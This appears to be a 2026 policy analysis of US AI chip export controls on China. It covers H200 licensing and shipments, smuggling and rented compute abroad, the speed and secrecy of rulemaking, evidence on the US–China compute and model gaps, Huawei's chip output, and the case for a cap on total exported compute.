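*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the January 2026 cap on H200 sales to China allowed about 890,000 chips, which would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over a projected baseline for 2026. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so that baseline is at most about 360,000 H100-equivalents. This is far below Epoch AI's estimate of the existing stock and makes more sense as one year's new supply. The 890,000 H200s would have increased the whole stock by almost half, which is still more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

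Very few H200s reached Chinese data centres. Chinese buyers ordered about 2 million of the chips in January, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Chinese customs blocked the chips that month. Two weeks later the Chinese government conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000. In May the US government licensed about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, though the *Financial Times* later reported the limit as 100,000.

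In late February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department still described the number in mainland China and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to five, the total is 30,000 to 50,000, or about 2% of China's compute stock at the end of 2025.

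AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. If the 600,000 chips exist, Beijing has a reserve equal to almost a third of China's stock, and any new US limit on shipments would come too late to prevent it.

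On the Chinese side, the government was the main obstacle. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Beijing also restricted H20 imports in 2025 after the US lifted its ban. Because China lacks some of these chips by choice, it is harder to estimate how much compute it would have without US export controls. But Beijing might be less determined to do without Nvidia if the US had never cut off supplies.

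None of these totals include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may outnumber any other kind. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price of the servers in the $2.5 billion indictment, the lost sales would come to about 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in one year, more than China's stock at the end of 2025. Not all of those chips would have served Chinese companies, but even a third of them would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled through 2025.

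### Acting without warning

CSIS blames slow decision-making in Washington for the HBM reserve. It likens the process to debating whether to launch a surprise attack and settling on "attacking without the surprise". Writing rules faster and keeping them secret could leave buyers less time to stockpile, but both have drawbacks.

Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) gives one reason for the delay. The US toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had argued for months against unilateral US restrictions, which they said would put them at a disadvantage to Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands, whose governments had not agreed to the toughest limits. The HBM ban was in the same package, so it was delayed too.

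The toolmakers had a point about machines, because if a foreign rival can fill the order after a sudden US ban, an American company loses the sale and China loses little. This concern matters much less for AI chips, since Nvidia has about 90% of the world market, according to an estimate CSIS cites. Washington could have handled HBM separately and perhaps saved several months, although it would still have needed to negotiate with South Korea, where Samsung is based.

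Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. Before the 2022 rule, Nvidia's engineers could have told officials how easily the company could make an A800, but asking them would have warned Nvidia that the rule was coming.

An interim final rule, like the one on remote access, lets the government act before the public comments. An "is-informed" letter is even faster. The government uses it to tell a particular company that certain exports need a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. IFP recommended such a letter to stop the H20 orders, and Nvidia disclosed shortly afterwards that the government had given it notice. A letter binds only the company that receives it, but that is enough when a product has only one seller.

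Even perfect secrecy would prevent only some early buying, because after October 2022 anyone in the industry could guess that more rules would follow. Months before the leak, Chinese firms were already buying more HBM, and one of CSIS's sources summed up the equipment purchases as "buy everything you can, while you can".

If secrecy halved B's early purchases in the example, from 100 units to 50, it would raise A's lead after three years from 24 times to about 28. Cutting the leak from two-fifths to one-fifth would raise the lead from 21 times to 33, and the benefit would keep growing. In early 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all US export controls. The bureau would probably gain more from extra enforcement staff than from keeping its plans secret.

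## Whether the effect has appeared and how to judge it

Judging whether the chip controls have worked means asking whether China added fewer chips because of them, whether its compute stock is smaller than it would otherwise have been, and whether its AI models are worse as a result. An effect on additions should appear within months of a control, an effect on the stock within a year or two, and an effect on models 12 to 30 months after the control. For the October 2023 rule, the window for models ended in April 2026.

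### Additions and stock

The controls almost certainly reduced additions to China's stock of compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast, reports that prices for controlled chips have risen inside China. A researcher on the programme estimated that Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each make up about a third of the computing capacity in China. Chinese companies probably would not buy so many smuggled chips if they could order them from Nvidia.

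But many chips got through. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is enough for over a million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 was 660,000, though the *No Red Flags* figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

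The effect on the stock is harder to establish because nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had kept a fifth of the world's compute, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of roughly 2 million. If its share would have fallen to a tenth even without the controls, they made almost no difference. US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire thinks the lack of chips is the main reason. If he is right, the estimate based on a fifth is closer to the truth.

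The compute gap has changed little since early 2025. RAND's chart from that spring implied that the US had just over six times as much compute as China. The Bloomberg researcher's estimate from November 2026 puts about 70% of the world's AI compute in the US and 10% in China, a ratio of seven. Rhodium Group, which counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, puts the ratio at six. Because these estimates use different methods, comparing them could miss a small change, but probably not a large one. In the two-country example, a control that blocks four-fifths of new chips widens the gap from 10 times to 17 times in one year.

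### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best US models. The method comes from school testing. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

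$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted the test results. On the resulting scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4's. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

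DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On one of the non-public tests, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics tests, the two models scored within four points of each other.

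CAISI wrote only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months, though some readers took its chart to mean that the gap was widening. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), suggests that the gap may be narrowing. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a US model from February, a gap of four months. CAISI had changed some of the tests between the two reports, so the apparent narrowing may not be real.

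In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest US models at cyber tasks. McGuire, who supports the controls, estimated in an interview in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was 6–8 months behind overall, and conceded that it was "not falling further behind".

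Other estimates are much lower. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a spring 2026 Asia Society essay, Alvin Graylin writes that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its controls. He gives no source or method for these numbers, though the lower one resembles DeepSeek's results for V4. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, rates China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but well behind in chips and cloud infrastructure.

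The answer also depends on the task. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model came fourth on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But by Moonshot's own figures, the model scored 38% on a test of scientific computing, while Astra scored 68%.

The nine-month gap that several reports cited in November 2026 is a forecast. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces it to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated the current gap at three to six months and thought it could reach nine if Chinese companies could no longer train on the outputs of US models.

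The best estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models seems to be six to eight months, with no clear trend. That is roughly what we would expect from the compute gap. If the US compute stock triples each year and the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, effective compute grows about 8.5 times a year. A country with a sixth of the compute is then about ten months behind, or a little less if it puts a larger share of its compute into its best models. The steady model gap is therefore evidence against the claim that the controls have constrained Chinese AI more each year, but it is consistent with the claim that compute matters, because the compute gap has been steady too.

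### Heim's forecasts

In October 2022, Heim expected the first controls to put China years behind. So far, this has been true of chips. In a 2026 text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith notes that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. But Chinese models are only months behind.

The January 2025 forecast that the effects were still to come had no date, so it is hard to judge. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. These figures are weak evidence that the gap has doubled, because the first compares two reasoning models and the second comes from a broad set of tests. McGuire, who would have every reason to point out a growing gap, didn't see one.

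Clearer signs of trouble came in November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late, Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, and Z.ai delayed a release because of the latest restrictions, according to EconoTimes. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia. These events loosely fit the forecast, but they came within weeks of the remote-access rule, which works quickly, so they provide little evidence about the slow effect on installed chips that Heim and Huang described.

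In April 2025 Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match US ones that year, and that the controls might have more effect later. By CAISI's measure, Chinese models did not catch up. The best one it had tested by April 2026 only equaled GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Heim seems to have overestimated Chinese models, which at least suggests that he wasn't skewing his forecasts to make the controls look effective.

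### When "not yet" stops being an answer

Defenders of the controls can respond to any impressive Chinese model by saying that the effect has not arrived yet. The United States has issued new rules almost every year since 2022, so there is always a recent rule whose effect isn't due. Because defenders could say this however good Chinese models became, it gives no reason to keep the policy.

The solution is to choose a date, a measure and a result that would count as failure before the outcome is known. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. On the growth rates above, that should put Chinese models about four months further behind. But CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far the same model lags differ by six months, so anyone who picks the measure afterwards can report either success or failure.

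A fair test of strict enforcement might look like this:

| Date | Measure | Expected | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | US compute divided by all compute available to Chinese firms | 12 times | Under 8 times |
| Mid-2029 | Model gap on a fixed set of tests, some of them not public | About 12 months | 8 months or less |

The later date allows 18 months for a chip shortage to result in weaker models. If the compute gap stays below 8 times, the controls have failed to keep chips from China. If it reaches 12 times but the model gap doesn't change, leading models depend less on compute than policymakers assume.

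Someone who thinks total compute matters more than model quality needs a different measure, and should say so now. User counts won't work, because China can gain users without having the compute to serve them. Graylin notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in April 2026. But many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, including companies abroad with their own chips. McGuire points out that Kimi K3 needs advanced cloud chips, almost all of which US firms make. Because foreign companies can serve these models, a shortage of chips for deployment also hurts China less than it first appears.

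### Changes that blur the test

The US has twice reopened sales, so nobody has observed what steadily tightening controls would do. How to account for the reversals depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether a chip shortage holds back AI should end when the US lifts the shortage, but a test of whether export controls work as a policy should count the reversals, because they are one of the ways in which the policy fails.

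Chips rented abroad cause a different problem, because they improve Chinese models without adding to China's stock. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned US chips in Thailand, and The Information reported that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad. K3 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of limits on shipments to China.

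Distillation may be the hardest factor to separate out. A company queries another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and trains its own model on the answers. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Graylin doubts this, noting that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that most labs distill from one another. McGuire says the leading US labs don't distill from their rivals, but he also says distillation replaces only part of the training process, and the rest still takes chips.

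In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively. According to Chinese researchers, the two companies' models now leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. If DeepSeek's researchers are right, this alone could add three to six months to the model gap, about as much as doubling the compute gap would. In that case, a wider model gap in 2028 could come from either the stricter policing or a larger compute gap.

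Comparing Chinese companies might help separate the effect of the chip shortage from that of distillation. Moonshot depended on rented Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek, the chip shortage is the likelier cause. If both slow down equally, distillation is more likely. The comparison would be rough, since the two companies also differ in staff and money.

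### Chinese chips

A delay of several years gives China time to make its own chips, but McGuire thinks it will not make nearly enough. He assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' published plans imply that it will be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

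So far the forecast looks accurate. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips deliver more than 25 times as much compute as Huawei's in 2026, which puts Huawei's compute at just under 4% of Nvidia's.

But a small share of Nvidia's output can be a lot of compute for China. If each of the 4 million chips performed as well as Huawei's 910C, at 60% of an H100, they would equal 2.4 million H100s, more than China's stock at the end of 2025. That is an upper limit, because the newer chips have less processing power than the 910C and McGuire's more likely case has half as many of them. McGuire's percentages are useful for judging whether China can catch up with the US, but they are consistent with China relieving much of its own shortage.

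Graylin argues that denying China US chips speeds up its search for alternatives. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) agree that the restrictions give China more reason to find alternatives, although they reduce its access to chips in the short term. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Alibaba also says it will train its next model on Chinese chips.

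Beijing's behaviour supports Graylin. In December 2025 McGuire thought China was refusing the H20 mainly as a bargaining tactic, to get better chips. The US then offered the far better H200, and Beijing held most of those back too. But the controls mainly increase demand for Chinese chips. Supply depends on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which the US and its allies also restrict. Graylin accepts that those restrictions have limited Chinese chipmakers in the near term.

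Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on supply. Under strict enforcement, the US closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under what Rhodium calls a transactional approach, Chinese firms can rent US chips through the big US cloud companies. The figures are the compute gap:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
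|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

In its most extreme form, Graylin's argument implies that strict enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese production and the transactional approach guarantees slow growth. If so, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would still give the US a larger lead in 2027. On these numbers, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but couldn't make them worse than the transactional approach by then. They could become worse later if a stronger Chinese chip industry kept growing. The table also leaves out the revenue that US firms would lose. Rhodium expects a muddled path between the two policies.

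### If decisive advances come soon

How much a delay of a few years matters depends on what happens in those years. The current debate centers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group writes that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but may soon be able to. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the US has a short window to use its compute lead. Anthropic also favors limits on the speed of frontier development, but thinks the US can accept them only if China slows down too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards self-improvement as another normal step in AI development.

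A new limit on chip exports imposed in December 2026 would first affect Chinese models between late 2027 and mid-2029. If the decisive advance came in 2027, the limit would come too late to weaken that year's Chinese models, and a new ban on chipmaking machines would come years too late. In that case, the chips already in service would matter most, along with measures that work within months, such as limits on rented compute.

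The compute gap could be decisive even if both countries have equally good models, because the country with more chips could run more AI systems that do research. Heim's argument about total compute therefore matters more if AI self-improvement is close.

Graylin argues that there is no finish line and points out that the US nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If he is right, a 12-fold lead in 2027 matters much less, and policy should focus on the gap in 2030 and beyond. That would favor controls on machines and memory over the chip limits that act fastest.

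### Limiting total compute

US rules have mostly restricted chips by how powerful each one is. An alternative is to limit the total computing power that US firms may sell to China in a year, whatever the generation of the chips.

The case for this is that buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips. It also estimated that the US would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A in China.

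A total limit could aim at a chosen gap. To keep US additions at 10 times China's, total Chinese additions must not exceed a tenth of US additions. In IFP's case without exports, China's own production supplies 1/31, so the room left for sales is

$$\frac{1}{10}-\frac{1}{31}\approx 0.07$$

or about 7% of US additions. But smuggling would have to come out of the same allowance. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents, was nearly 5% of US additions if the US received 70% of the world's new compute. Smugglers would have used up about two-thirds of the allowance before Nvidia legally sold a single chip.

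The January 2026 cap on H200 sales is a partial step toward limiting China's total compute, but it counts each chip model separately and leaves out chips that China makes or smuggles. A cap on the total would need better estimates of Chinese production. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips before McGuire doubled the top figure. The cap would also need separate limits for processing power and memory bandwidth, or sellers could again fill the quota with deployment chips like the H20.

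A total limit also would not prevent one very large training run. At 2025 levels, 7% of US additions is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. By McGuire's count, the largest data centre in the world had about 275,000 at the end of that year, so a single Chinese company with the whole quota could have built a bigger one. A limit per buyer would deal with this, and the US government already set one when it licensed the H200.

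Even with these problems, a total limit seems better than a threshold for individual chips if the government can keep smuggling low. It would also require the government to publish its target gap, so anyone could check a year later whether it had met the target.
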